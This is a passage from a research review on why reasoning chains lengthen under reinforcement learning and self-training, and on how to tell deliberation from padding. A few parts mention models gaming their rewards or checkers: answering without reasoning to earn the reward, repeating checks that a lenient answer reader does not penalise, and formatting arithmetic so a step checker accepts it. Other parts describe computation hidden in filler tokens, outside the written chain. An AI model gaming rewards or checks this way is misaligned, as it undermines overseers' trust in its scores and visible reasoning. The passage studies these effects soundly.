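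Outputs grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the training reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's outputs kept getting longer, whereas Dr. GRPO kept length under control. Wrong outputs on five mathematics tests were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. A similar contrast appeared in a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining, where ordinary GRPO made reward and length rise together. That pattern could easily have been mistaken for a model learning to reason at length.

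So the division accounts for much of the late growth and much of the length of wrong outputs, but not for the early growth under Dr. GRPO. One plausible cause of the early growth is that longer outputs were right more often. An answer filter should also favour longer chains from a small pretrained model that often fails, such as this one. Liu and colleagues did not compare long and short outputs for the same question, so this remains a hypothesis.

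The early growth might also reflect useful habits such as rechecking, but these were present before reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero was trained from, its outputs already included phrases such as "wait" and "let's check if we made an error". R1-Zero used them more often, though outputs that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. If rechecking did raise the pass rate, training on a set filtered to keep only correct answers would also make it more common.

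Several teams had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method whose formula does not divide by output length. Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divided by length anyway. Growth in those runs is therefore not independent evidence that models lengthen their reasoning because it helps.

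### Training with and without the wrong outputs

The closest comparison with answer-filtered self-training is in *RL in Name Only?* by Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each version of the training ran for 300 steps. At every step, the latest model generated five outputs per question, each capped at 1,024 tokens. The filtered versions skipped questions whose outputs were all correct or all wrong.

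The first version fine-tuned on only the correct outputs. The second also used the incorrect outputs as negative examples, giving equal weight to lowering their probability and raising that of the correct ones. The third used GRPO. The table shows accuracy on the test puzzles and the change in output length.

| Training | Final accuracy | Length of right outputs | Length of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
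| Right outputs only | 53.6% | Roughly constant | Similar to right outputs |
| Right and wrong outputs | 65.9% | Slight growth | Fell, then grew substantially |
| GRPO | 71.4% | Slight growth | Fell, then grew substantially |

Fine-tuning on correct outputs alone did not lengthen the reasoning, even with fresh samples at every step. Adding wrong outputs reproduced GRPO's pattern, with most of the growth in wrong outputs. This is the strongest evidence that learning from wrong outputs causes length growth that filtering for correct answers alone does not.

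A changing mix of puzzles could explain some of the growth. As a model improves, the puzzles it still gets wrong are harder on average, and harder puzzles may lead to longer outputs. In the version trained only on right outputs, the number of wrong outputs also fell without such growth. But that version solved fewer puzzles, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the way training shares the advantage equally among an output's tokens and scales it by length. Their experiment shows that wrong outputs matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling, because they didn't compare training on wrong outputs with and without it. Lowering the probability of the end token in wrong outputs could also have contributed. The length results come from one small model on one type of puzzle.

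A version trained only on wrong outputs solved none of the Countdown test puzzles, but it matched the other versions on GSM8K's grade-school math problems.

*Residual Advantage* (2026), which adds guidance from a teacher model to reinforcement learning, shows the same split between right and wrong outputs at much greater lengths. In its single run with a 4-billion-weight model, right outputs grew but stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average. Wrong outputs grew more sharply, then mostly averaged between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, close to the cap. The reward penalized length only in right outputs, which accounts for part of the difference.

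### Growth without the length division

Dividing by each output's length cannot be the only cause of the growth, because outputs also became longer in Chaudhry's GRPO runs on number puzzles, which didn't do this. Those runs, which had far more truncation than filtered fine-tuning, used the normalization from DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. As Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) write it in *LSPO*, DAPO adds up the loss over all the tokens in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens, so a token in a long wrong output gets the same penalty as a token in a short one. The runs also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model.

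Chaudhry's control runs show that the growth depended on rewarding correctness. One control used the same questions and settings as a normal GRPO run but assigned rewards at random. On the test puzzles, 4.7% of its outputs hit the cap, compared with 4.3% for the original model and 6.7% for the normal run with the same random seed. On the harder puzzles, the rates were 7.5% for the control, 13.0% for the original model and 46.5% for the normal run. GRPO's updates alone are therefore not enough to lengthen outputs, though this control had only one seed.

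At least two explanations fit these results. Longer outputs may have been right more often. This is possible because the original model's correct chains were short, typically a few hundred tokens. Or the penalty on wrong outputs may have made the model less likely to stop. Only the first could affect filtered fine-tuning on the same puzzles, which ran for at most three rounds. Chaudhry did not separate the effect of failures from that of fresh samples.

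### Questions the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues propose that outputs grow because the training questions are too hard. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it failed even with extensive sampling, so every output earned the same reward of −0.5. As the outputs got longer, the training loss fell.

Their explanation depends on how PPO assigns credit. A second network, the value network, predicts the reward as the output unfolds, and PPO passes the difference between the actual and predicted reward back through the tokens. A setting called λ makes this signal fade. With λ at the common value of 0.95, each token gets 95% of the signal that reaches the token after it, so a token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of the penalty. Most of the penalty therefore falls on the last few dozen tokens. Averaged over an output of T tokens,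 the loss is approximately

−R / (T · (1 − λ))

where R is the reward minus the value network's prediction just before the end. If R is −0.5, the average loss is about 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000.

A lower loss for longer outputs doesn't by itself show that training will lengthen them, because each update changes only the probabilities of tokens in outputs whose lengths are already fixed. A more direct mechanism is that the penalty falls mainly on the ending, so the model becomes less likely to end there. This still requires the value network to be inaccurate, because if it learned to predict −0.5 exactly, R would be zero and there would be no penalty.

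The explanation does not apply to GRPO for questions the model never solves. When every output is wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems of this kind, and its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model was still active in the loss, and they suggest this penalty was lower for short outputs. Without it, as in Chaudhry's runs, such questions would have no effect.

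Training on problems that the model sometimes solved shortened its outputs, the opposite of the PPO result. Fatemi and colleagues assembled three sets of four AIME problems, with average pass rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. On every set, with both PPO and GRPO, outputs became shorter as accuracy rose. They then trained the same model with PPO on eight problems from the hardest level of MATH. Its average output on 500 MATH test problems fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. On multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, outputs fell from 2,597 tokens to 821, while accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%.

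Fatemi and colleagues see these reductions as support for their analysis of the loss. But the model already wrote long chains, and its shorter ones were correct more often, so selecting for correct answers alone would also shorten its outputs. The PPO run on unsolvable problems better distinguishes the two explanations, because it produced no correct outputs for an answer filter to keep.

PPO's settings can also reverse its effect on length. With λ set to 1, the loss formula no longer favors long wrong outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO also usually applies a penalty at every token for drifting from the original model, and that the total penalty may limit length.

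### Runs in which length fell or stayed the same

Reinforcement learning does not always make outputs longer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median output of both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B became shorter during training, whether the rewards were accurate or deliberately noisy. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), every trained model averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on 500 MATH problems, compared with 466 for the original model.

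On open-ended requests in the same study, the models trained with an answer check averaged about 440 tokens, down from 668. A model trained on chat requests with a learned reward model averaged 729. So the type of reward and the training questions affected length even when the test requests were the same.

Length can also collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO drove average output length almost to zero on audio questions. The model could apparently earn the reward with a short answer and no reasoning. When the reward also scored the quality of the reasoning and nothing penalized length, outputs grew until training became unstable.

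The choice of training questions alone can determine whether outputs grow or shrink. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's outputs collapsed in length when it trained on ViRL39k, a set of questions with images, but grew when the training data also included DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems. Both runs used GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

The same paper separates length changes due to the reward from those due to the loss formula. When the reward only checks answers, its effect on length comes from the covariance between length and correctness, as in answer-filtered self-training.

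### What reinforcement learning adds to an answer filter

When longer chains are right more often, both kinds of training can increase length. The evidence suggests three differences that could make this growth larger in reinforcement learning or cause additional growth.

The first is the penalty on wrong outputs, which may also help preserve variety. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which has no such penalty, quickly made a model's outputs less varied. RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first but fell behind later. Having less variety to select from could also make length stop growing early.

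An improved version of RAFT finished slightly less accurate than GRPO, averaging 56.1% against 56.3% on three mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on failures did not always help, and including questions whose outputs were all wrong could substantially reduce accuracy.

Self-training and reinforcement learning also differ in how often the model draws fresh samples. It did so three times in Chaudhry's longest self-training run, compared with 300 times with GRPO. DeepSeek-AI used each batch of 8,192 outputs for 16 updates, so R1-Zero's 10,400 steps involved about 650 fresh batches.

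Suppose 20% of outputs start in a long style, and each refresh raises the odds of that style by 1%. Its share is 20.5% after three refreshes, 83% after 300, and 99% after 650. A preference too weak to measure in a few rounds of self-training could therefore dominate a long reinforcement learning run. The updates also accumulate in the same model, as in RAFT. DeepSeek-AI penalized drift from a reference model but replaced that reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't keep length near its starting value.

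Frequent refreshes amplify an existing preference but do not create one. In Samineni and colleagues' experiment, the version trained only on correct outputs had as many refreshes as GRPO, but the length of its outputs barely changed.

GRPO also weights questions differently. If the model solves one question once in eight attempts and another seven times in eight, an answer filter with no per-question limit keeps one chain for the hard question and seven for the easy one. GRPO gives the correct outputs for each question the same total weight, √7 or about 2.65, because the single success on the hard question gets a much larger advantage.

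Questions that the model always solves have no effect on GRPO training, because every answer in the group gets the same reward, but they supply the most chains in self-training. In Chaudhry's runs on questions of mixed difficulty, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. Most of the extra groups probably came from questions the model had learned to solve every time. If longer reasoning helps on hard questions, losing the easy ones would make GRPO favour longer chains more strongly than an answer filter does.

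R1-Zero combined all of these influences with a higher token cap late in training, so its length curve can't show how much each contributed or how much growth would have occurred without learning from failures. A second run from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with the same questions and number of refreshes but trained only on correct outputs, would isolate the effect of learning from failures.

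## Is the added text deliberation or padding?

Most long reasoning chains contain both deliberation and padding. In one closely studied model, more than half of the reasoning comes after the answer has stopped changing. But that text is hard to recognize while the model is still writing it, and simple rules for stopping early lower accuracy. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps both useful and useless text when that answer is right.

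Researchers use five kinds of test to tell deliberation from padding.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure repetition | How much of a chain restates earlier text | Steps that look alike but are all necessary |
| Stop the chain early and ask for an answer | Whether the later text changed the answer | The value of a check that could have found a mistake but didn't |
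| Remove or alter steps | Whether the answer depends on those steps | Steps that mainly influence what the model writes next |
| Replace text with filler, such as dots | Whether the words matter or only the extra tokens | What the model computes while it processes the filler |
| Compare length with difficulty | Whether the model writes more when a problem needs more work | Which parts of a chain are useful |

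### Repetitive chains pass the filter

To measure repetition, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, convert each step of a chain into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A step counts as repetitive if its embedding is too close to that of another step already counted. The share of non-repetitive steps is

ρ = non-repetitive steps / all steps

A 20-step chain with five repetitive steps has ρ = 0.75.

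Zhong and colleagues tested how repetition affects self-training on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write long chains using 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples, then had it answer each new question ten times. They then trained it on one correct chain per question, comparing four ways to choose the chain: highest ρ, lowest ρ, shortest or random.

After one round, training on the most repetitive chains produced longer outputs and lower accuracy than training on randomly chosen chains. Training on the least repetitive chains largely avoided both problems. Training on the shortest chains made outputs shorter but lowered accuracy.

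This is direct evidence that padding can pass an answer filter and that a model can learn to produce it. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of repetition, because repetitive chains are probably longer and may come from attempts that were going badly. But if length were the only problem, the shortest chains should have been the best choice. The result covers only one small model and one set of questions.

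The full method, HSIR, estimates repetition from the model's internal activations instead of a separate embedding model. Zhong and colleagues compared this filter with one that discards unusually long chains, again after one round with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Correct chains used for training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.6% | 1,424 | 69.8% | 1,382 |
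| Unusually long chains removed | 42.4% | 1,321 | 70.7% | 1,266 |
| Repetitive chains removed | 42.7% | 1,260 | 71.3% | 1,256 |

The two filters differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so the advantage of measuring repetition over measuring length is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that consecutive steps in a mathematical derivation can be similar in meaning and still be essential.

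They also report average output length after every round, which most studies of repeated self-training leave out. The figures below are averages over three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MedQA and GSM8K.

| Method | Tokens at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1,536 | 1,379 | 1,328 | 1,288 |
| ReST-EM | 1,536 | 1,268 | 1,160 | 1,114 |

Neither method selected for short chains, and the filter let repetitive ones through, yet outputs became shorter in every round, by a smaller amount each time. This would be expected if correct chains were shorter on average, since each round restarted from the original model. But the filter was not the only influence on length. The training loss favoured short chains because it divided by chain length, and sampling stopped at 2,048 tokens. More training on DeepSeek-R1's chains, without any self-generated ones,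 also reduced the average to 1,392 tokens.

### When checking becomes a habit

Repeated checking can also make outputs longer during reinforcement learning. In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to give a quick answer, check it, try again if the answer was wrong and then summarize the solution. After training, the model wrote longer responses than a copy trained on ordinary question answering. Most of the extra length came from the checking stage, where the model confirmed the same answer several times.

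Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" became less common in the same run. Counting them would have suggested that the reasoning was becoming more direct.

Chung and colleagues think the program that read the answers encouraged the repetition. It used only the last answer, so another check carried no penalty and gave the model a chance to change a wrong verdict. They suggest allowing only one answer but didn't test this. Accuracy averaged 49.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 45.9% for the ordinary copy, though the experiment doesn't show whether the repeated checks contributed.

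They also point out that GRPO rewards any dead ends and pointless checks in a correct output. Answer-filtered self-training has the same problem.

Scores can therefore improve even when some of the added text is padding. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes adding long reasoning chains to the fine-tuning data of a general-purpose chat model. A larger share of long chains improved its scores in science and mathematics but also made it reflect and backtrack excessively. In one example, the model nearly solves a problem about number bases, starts again with a second method, and then explains why its approach worked before giving the answer. The report gives no figures for this experiment, and the chains were not selected by repeated self-training.

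### How much text comes after the answer has settled?

Stopping a chain partway and asking for an answer shows whether the rest of the chain changes the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used this test and also inserted mistakes into chains to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the chain varied considerably between tasks and had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. They depended on it most in AQuA and LogiQA, which test algebra and logic. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on the chain more for these questions because they had trouble answering them without one.

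In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used early stopping to measure padding in Qwen3.5-9B, which writes much longer chains. He interrupted each chain every 2,048 tokens and had the model give an answer. He counted the answer as settled at the first interruption where it matched the final answer and did not change afterward.

Suppose a 12,000-token chain gives the answers 15, 15, 15, 12 and 12 at its five interruptions and ends with 12. The answer settles at the fourth interruption, after 8,192 tokens, so the last 3,808 tokens did not change it. A rule that stopped after three matching answers would have stopped at 6,144 tokens with the answer 15.

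Lorup then trained the model on its shortest correct chains to produce Concise-9B. The table compares the two models on 1,276 hard problems and on 2,275 mixed questions in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and programming.

| Average tokens per chain | Hard, original | Hard, Concise-9B | Mixed, original | Mixed, Concise-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer settles | 7,379 | 6,349 | 3,880 | 3,521 |
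| After the answer settles | 8,677 | 4,403 | 6,849 | 3,293 |
| Share after | 54% | 41% | 64% | 48% |

More than half of the original model's reasoning came after its answer had settled. For wrong answers, the share was 59% on both sets, and the model generated thousands more tokens without correcting the mistake.

Reading the chains would reveal much less of this text, because the model could often give its final answer long before it wrote that answer as a conclusion. Lorup found that only 5% to 11% of tokens came after the first written statement of the answer that the model never later contradicted.

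Stopping each chain as soon as its answer settled would have cut the original model's output to 44% of its usual length on the hard problems and 35% on the mixed questions, without changing any answers. However, that requires knowing the final answer in advance. Stopping after three matching answers used 45% of the usual tokens on the hard problems but lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. On the mixed questions, it used 56% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

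Training removed the extra text more safely. Across both sets, 86% of the tokens Concise-9B saved came from text after the answer settled. With a 32,000-token cap, its accuracy was within one point of the original model's on 8,983 test problems.

The part before the answer settled also became 12% shorter, apparently partly because Concise-9B had learned to reach some answers sooner. It solved 930 of the hard problems, whereas the original model would have solved 866 if it had stopped at the same lengths. Fresh samples from the original model accounted for about 19 of the 64 extra problems.

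But training also removed some deliberation. When Lorup let truncated chains continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer hard problems than the original model, with a margin of error from 1 to 49. Fifteen of the 25 were competition mathematics problems. The lower cap had hidden this loss because it cut off the original model more often.

### Why an unnecessary recheck can still be worthwhile

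Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and a recheck corrects one in five wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. The recheck raises accuracy to 92% but changes the answer in only 2% of chains. Deleting it afterwards from any of the other 98% would leave the answer unchanged, but a model that never rechecked would lose two percentage points of accuracy.

Filtering for correct answers makes rechecks look even less useful. In this example, about 98% of the kept chains have a recheck that only confirms a right answer. Nearly every recheck in the training data would therefore look like padding, even though rechecking as a habit is deliberation. Whether a recheck was worth making depends on how likely it was, beforehand, to find a mistake.

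Actual models gain a similar amount from rechecking, but use many tokens to do it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every point where a chain reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the segments between consecutive possible answers left the answer unchanged, and in most cases under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

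The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, although rechecking would be more useful on the hard ones. A method for stopping the rechecks early cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Text that changes nothing in its own chain can still be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took correct chains that reached the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first through the sixth answer. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The models trained on the longest chains were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, although they were trained on about half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3 points.

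Kang and colleagues suggest that chains with many rechecks show a model several ways to solve a problem. This could explain why their result differs from that of Zhong and colleagues, who selected chains whose steps were close in meaning. A second solution by another method may be useful training data, while a restatement of the first is not. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies also used different models and questions. Kang and colleagues' chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, so the models weren't trained on their own output.

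Further text can also do harm. Zhong and colleagues noticed that some failed chains reach the right answer and then abandon it. An ordinary answer filter discards these chains, including the sound reasoning at the start. The researchers instead cut each chain where the right answer appeared, had the model finish from there, and added the successful ones to the training data. After one round, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MedQA was 44.5%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary filtering, and its outputs were 9% shorter. Some of the gain may have come from having more training chains for hard questions.

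### Which steps affect the answer?

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps by making small random changes to the numbers in them. After each change, they had the model answer immediately and measured the probability it gave to its original final answer.

If a step repeats an earlier calculation, altering only the repeat may change nothing, because the original is still there. Zhao and colleagues therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

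Score = ½ · (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

For example, altering a recheck might lower the probability of the answer from 95% to 94% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60% to 10% when they are not. The recheck's score is the average of the two drops, ½ · (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. The first test alone would have made the recheck look almost useless.

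On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, which a reader would probably have taken for real work.

A step with a low score isn't necessarily padding. The model answers straight after the step, so the test doesn't measure how the step would have influenced the rest of the chain. A decision to use a particular method, for example, might barely change the immediate answer but determine what the model writes next. This may be one reason later steps tended to score higher.

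In a more demanding test, Zhao and colleagues removed many steps at once. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They then fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 chains with the low-scoring half removed. Its average output on MATH fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. Much of the deleted text was therefore unnecessary both for answering from a finished chain and for learning to write one.

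### When meaningless text helps

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning chains with dots, which removed the meaning but kept the extra tokens. Commercial models did no better with the dots than when they answered immediately, so the words in a chain seemed to matter.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can learn to use dots before its answer to improve its accuracy. They trained a small model with 34 million weights to decide whether a list of number groups contains three that add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (0, 5), (7, 5) and (3, 0) add up to (10, 10), which counts as (0, 0). The model reached 100% accuracy with the dots, but without them its accuracy stayed low even after five times as much training.

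The dots help because the model performs calculations at every token position, whatever the token is. At each dot, it can add one pair of groups and then look for a third that completes the sum, and it can do this for all the dots in parallel. The model learned to do this only when its training also included written chains that divided the problem into independent parts, and it did not learn from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results.

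Dots can't replace a written chain when each step needs the result of the one before, because the model has nowhere to write that result down. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a strong version of this limit for a simplified type of model. Determining whether a string has an odd number of ones requires a written chain proportional in length to the string, while the number of dots required would grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

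Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 improved much less, from 21% to 24%, on questions that required it to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

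Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results from the model's activations at the filler positions. When they replaced those activations with ones from another question, the model's answer often shifted towards that question's answer, so the model was using these positions to calculate. The calculation resembled the one behind an ordinary immediate answer, spread over more positions, rather than a hidden version of a written chain of thought.

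How much filler text helps depends on the model, the task and the type of filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables but not do arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it to nearly zero. No filler matched a written chain of thought.

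Meaningless dots are not padding if they raise the chance of a right answer. An empty phrase such as "let me think about this again" could help in the same way, so deleting the phrase and replacing it with dots test different things. If deleting it lowers accuracy but replacing it does not, the extra tokens helped but the words themselves did not matter. If neither changes accuracy, the phrase is padding.

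Most of these experiments replaced written reasoning with filler. They don't show that filler helps a model that has already written thousands of tokens, so they are weak evidence that repetition in long chains is useful.

A related test checks whether a model relied on its chain of thought at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't need the chain for that question. If the answer changes, the chain affected it, though not necessarily for the better.

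### Does length follow difficulty?

If a model deliberates, it should generally write more when a problem needs more steps. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because nobody knows exactly how much work each one requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) instead used mazes, whose difficulty can be measured precisely by counting the operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to solve them.

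A model trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes with written records of A*'s search found a correct path in 80% of new mazes of the same type. Its chains on these mazes tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. On other types of maze, this relation weakened or disappeared. Grids with no walls should have been the easiest, but the model solved only 5 out of 100, and some of its chains ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens.

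Palod and colleagues conclude that length mainly reflects how far a problem is from the training data. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same research group, reports a correlation of 0.02 between the model's chain length and A*'s on unfamiliar mazes. For a model trained on another type of maze, the correlation was 0.197. Ranking the chains by length gave a higher correlation of 0.509, so extreme lengths may have partly hidden a moderate relation.

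These were small models that had learned to imitate one algorithm, so general language models may not fail in the same way. Hassid and colleagues found that large reasoning models did write longer chains for harder questions, although among chains for the same question, shorter ones were more often right. Length can therefore increase with difficulty even when much of a chain is padding, such as unnecessary rechecks on easy problems.

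### Right answers from flawed reasoning

An answer filter also lets through chains with mistakes, such as one that states that 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the right answer, 45. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested adding a program that checks the steps. The program recalculates the arithmetic, looks for quantities that change without explanation and rejects impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

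Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions for each of 7,473 GSM8K problems. About 78% had the right answer, but roughly a third of those failed the other checks. Zhang then ran five rounds of training with different rules for which solutions to keep. Each round continued from the latest model. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

| Solutions kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
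|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| All with the right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

The answer filter prevented the collapse that followed unfiltered training, but accuracy stopped rising after about three rounds. With the step checks, it kept rising. This supports the concern that repeated training on flawed chains can teach a model their flaws, although the results come from one model on fairly easy problems.

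The checks are also approximate. A solution passes the arithmetic check if at least 80% of its readable calculations are correct, so some mistakes remain. Solutions with no readable calculations, about 22% of the right-answer solutions in the first round, pass automatically. The program could also reject sound reasoning if it misreads a calculation. Based on a manual review of 100 rejected solutions, Zhang estimates false rejection rates of 1.8% to 3.5%.

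Checking steps does not remove padding, because a correct calculation passes however many times the model repeats it. Zhang doesn't report chain lengths, but after five rounds the correct solutions averaged 5.8 calculations that the checking program could read with the step checks and 4.4 with the answer filter alone. The checks may have made the reasoning longer as well as more accurate, or they may have taught the model to write its arithmetic in a form the program could read.

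## Can self-training be made to shorten chains without losing accuracy?

Self-training can shorten chains with little change in average accuracy. Chains shorten most on easy questions, and accuracy is most likely to drop on hard ones.

### Training on the shortest correct chain

Keeping every chain that reaches the correct answer lowers the average chain length for a question only if shorter chains are correct more often. If the correct chains differ in length, keeping only the shortest gives a lower average than keeping them all.

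*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model wrote 16 chains per question, then trained once on the shortest correct chain for each question. In a stronger version, the model wrote another 16 chains after seeing eight short worked examples by GPT-4o, and trained on the shortest correct chain from the two batches combined. The table gives averages over the five models.

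| Training data | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Shortest correct chain of 16 | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| Shortest correct chain, with short examples | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |
| Human-written solutions | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |

With the shortest of 16, the models' percentage reductions in length average 13% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. With the short examples, they average 36% and 24%, or 30% overall. Average accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy fell 2.2 points on GSM8K and rose one point on MATH, where the test had only 500 problems.

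Human-written solutions shortened the output most but also reduced accuracy far more. The short examples don't have to come from a stronger model, however. In a lower-compute version with one extra sample per question, examples from the model's own output cut length on GSM8K by 22%, compared with 27% for examples from GPT-4o.

Some of the text that training removed was plainly padding. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white, and the task is to find the total. The original Llama-3.1-8B described each step before doing it and repeated the numbers in the question. After training, it only halved two and added the result to the two blue bolts.

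### Why extra samples help less and less

Suppose a question already has n correct chains. If the next correct chain comes from the same distribution, its chance of being the shortest so far is 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. That is 50% for the second chain and about 6% for the seventeenth. Going from n chains to 2n therefore produces, on average,

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(2n) ≈ ln 2 ≈ 0.7

new shortest chains, whether n is 8 or 128. Each doubling of the sampling cost brings roughly the same small saving. Munkhbat and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with length falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Showing the model a few short human-written examples shortened its chains more than choosing the best of 256 ordinary samples.

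Making the choice separately for each question also matters. In the earlier pair, the easy question had 150-token chains and the hard one had 600-token chains, so keeping the shortest half of all correct chains would leave only the easy question in the training data.

When Munkhbat and colleagues pooled the questions in this way, output became 36% shorter, compared with 29% when they chose chains question by question. But the models kept 96% of their original accuracy instead of 99%, and Gemma-2-2B kept only 76% instead of 91%. With the question-by-question rule, output shrank by 20% to 40% on the two easiest levels of MATH and by less on harder levels.

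### Charging for each token

Choosing the shortest correct chain ignores how much the reasoning helped. De Sabbata and colleagues instead score a chain z by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, minus a cost for its length:

R(z) = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here x is the question, y the right answer, l(z) the number of tokens in chain z, and γ the penalty per token. The probabilities come from the model itself. For each question, the model writes four chains, and training keeps those scoring above the average for that question.

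The middle term, log p(y | x), is the same for all four chains, so it doesn't affect which ones are selected. Selection depends only on whether a longer chain raises the probability of the right answer enough to offset its extra tokens.

Suppose a chain's score is the natural log of the probability of the correct answer, minus 0.01 per token. On a hard question, a 100-token chain brings the probability to 40% and a 150-token chain brings it to 90%. The longer chain scores higher because it gains 0.81 from the higher probability and loses 0.50 for the extra 50 tokens. On an easy question, where the probabilities are 98% and 99%, the longer chain gains only 0.01 for the same penalty, so the shorter chain scores higher.

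Compared with the STaR baseline, this reward cut output by 23% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 32% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 2.7 and 1.6 points higher, respectively, but both differences were within the margins of error. The smaller model shortened its chains more on questions it could answer without reasoning (44%) than on the rest (26%). The larger model shortened its chains by 31% on both.

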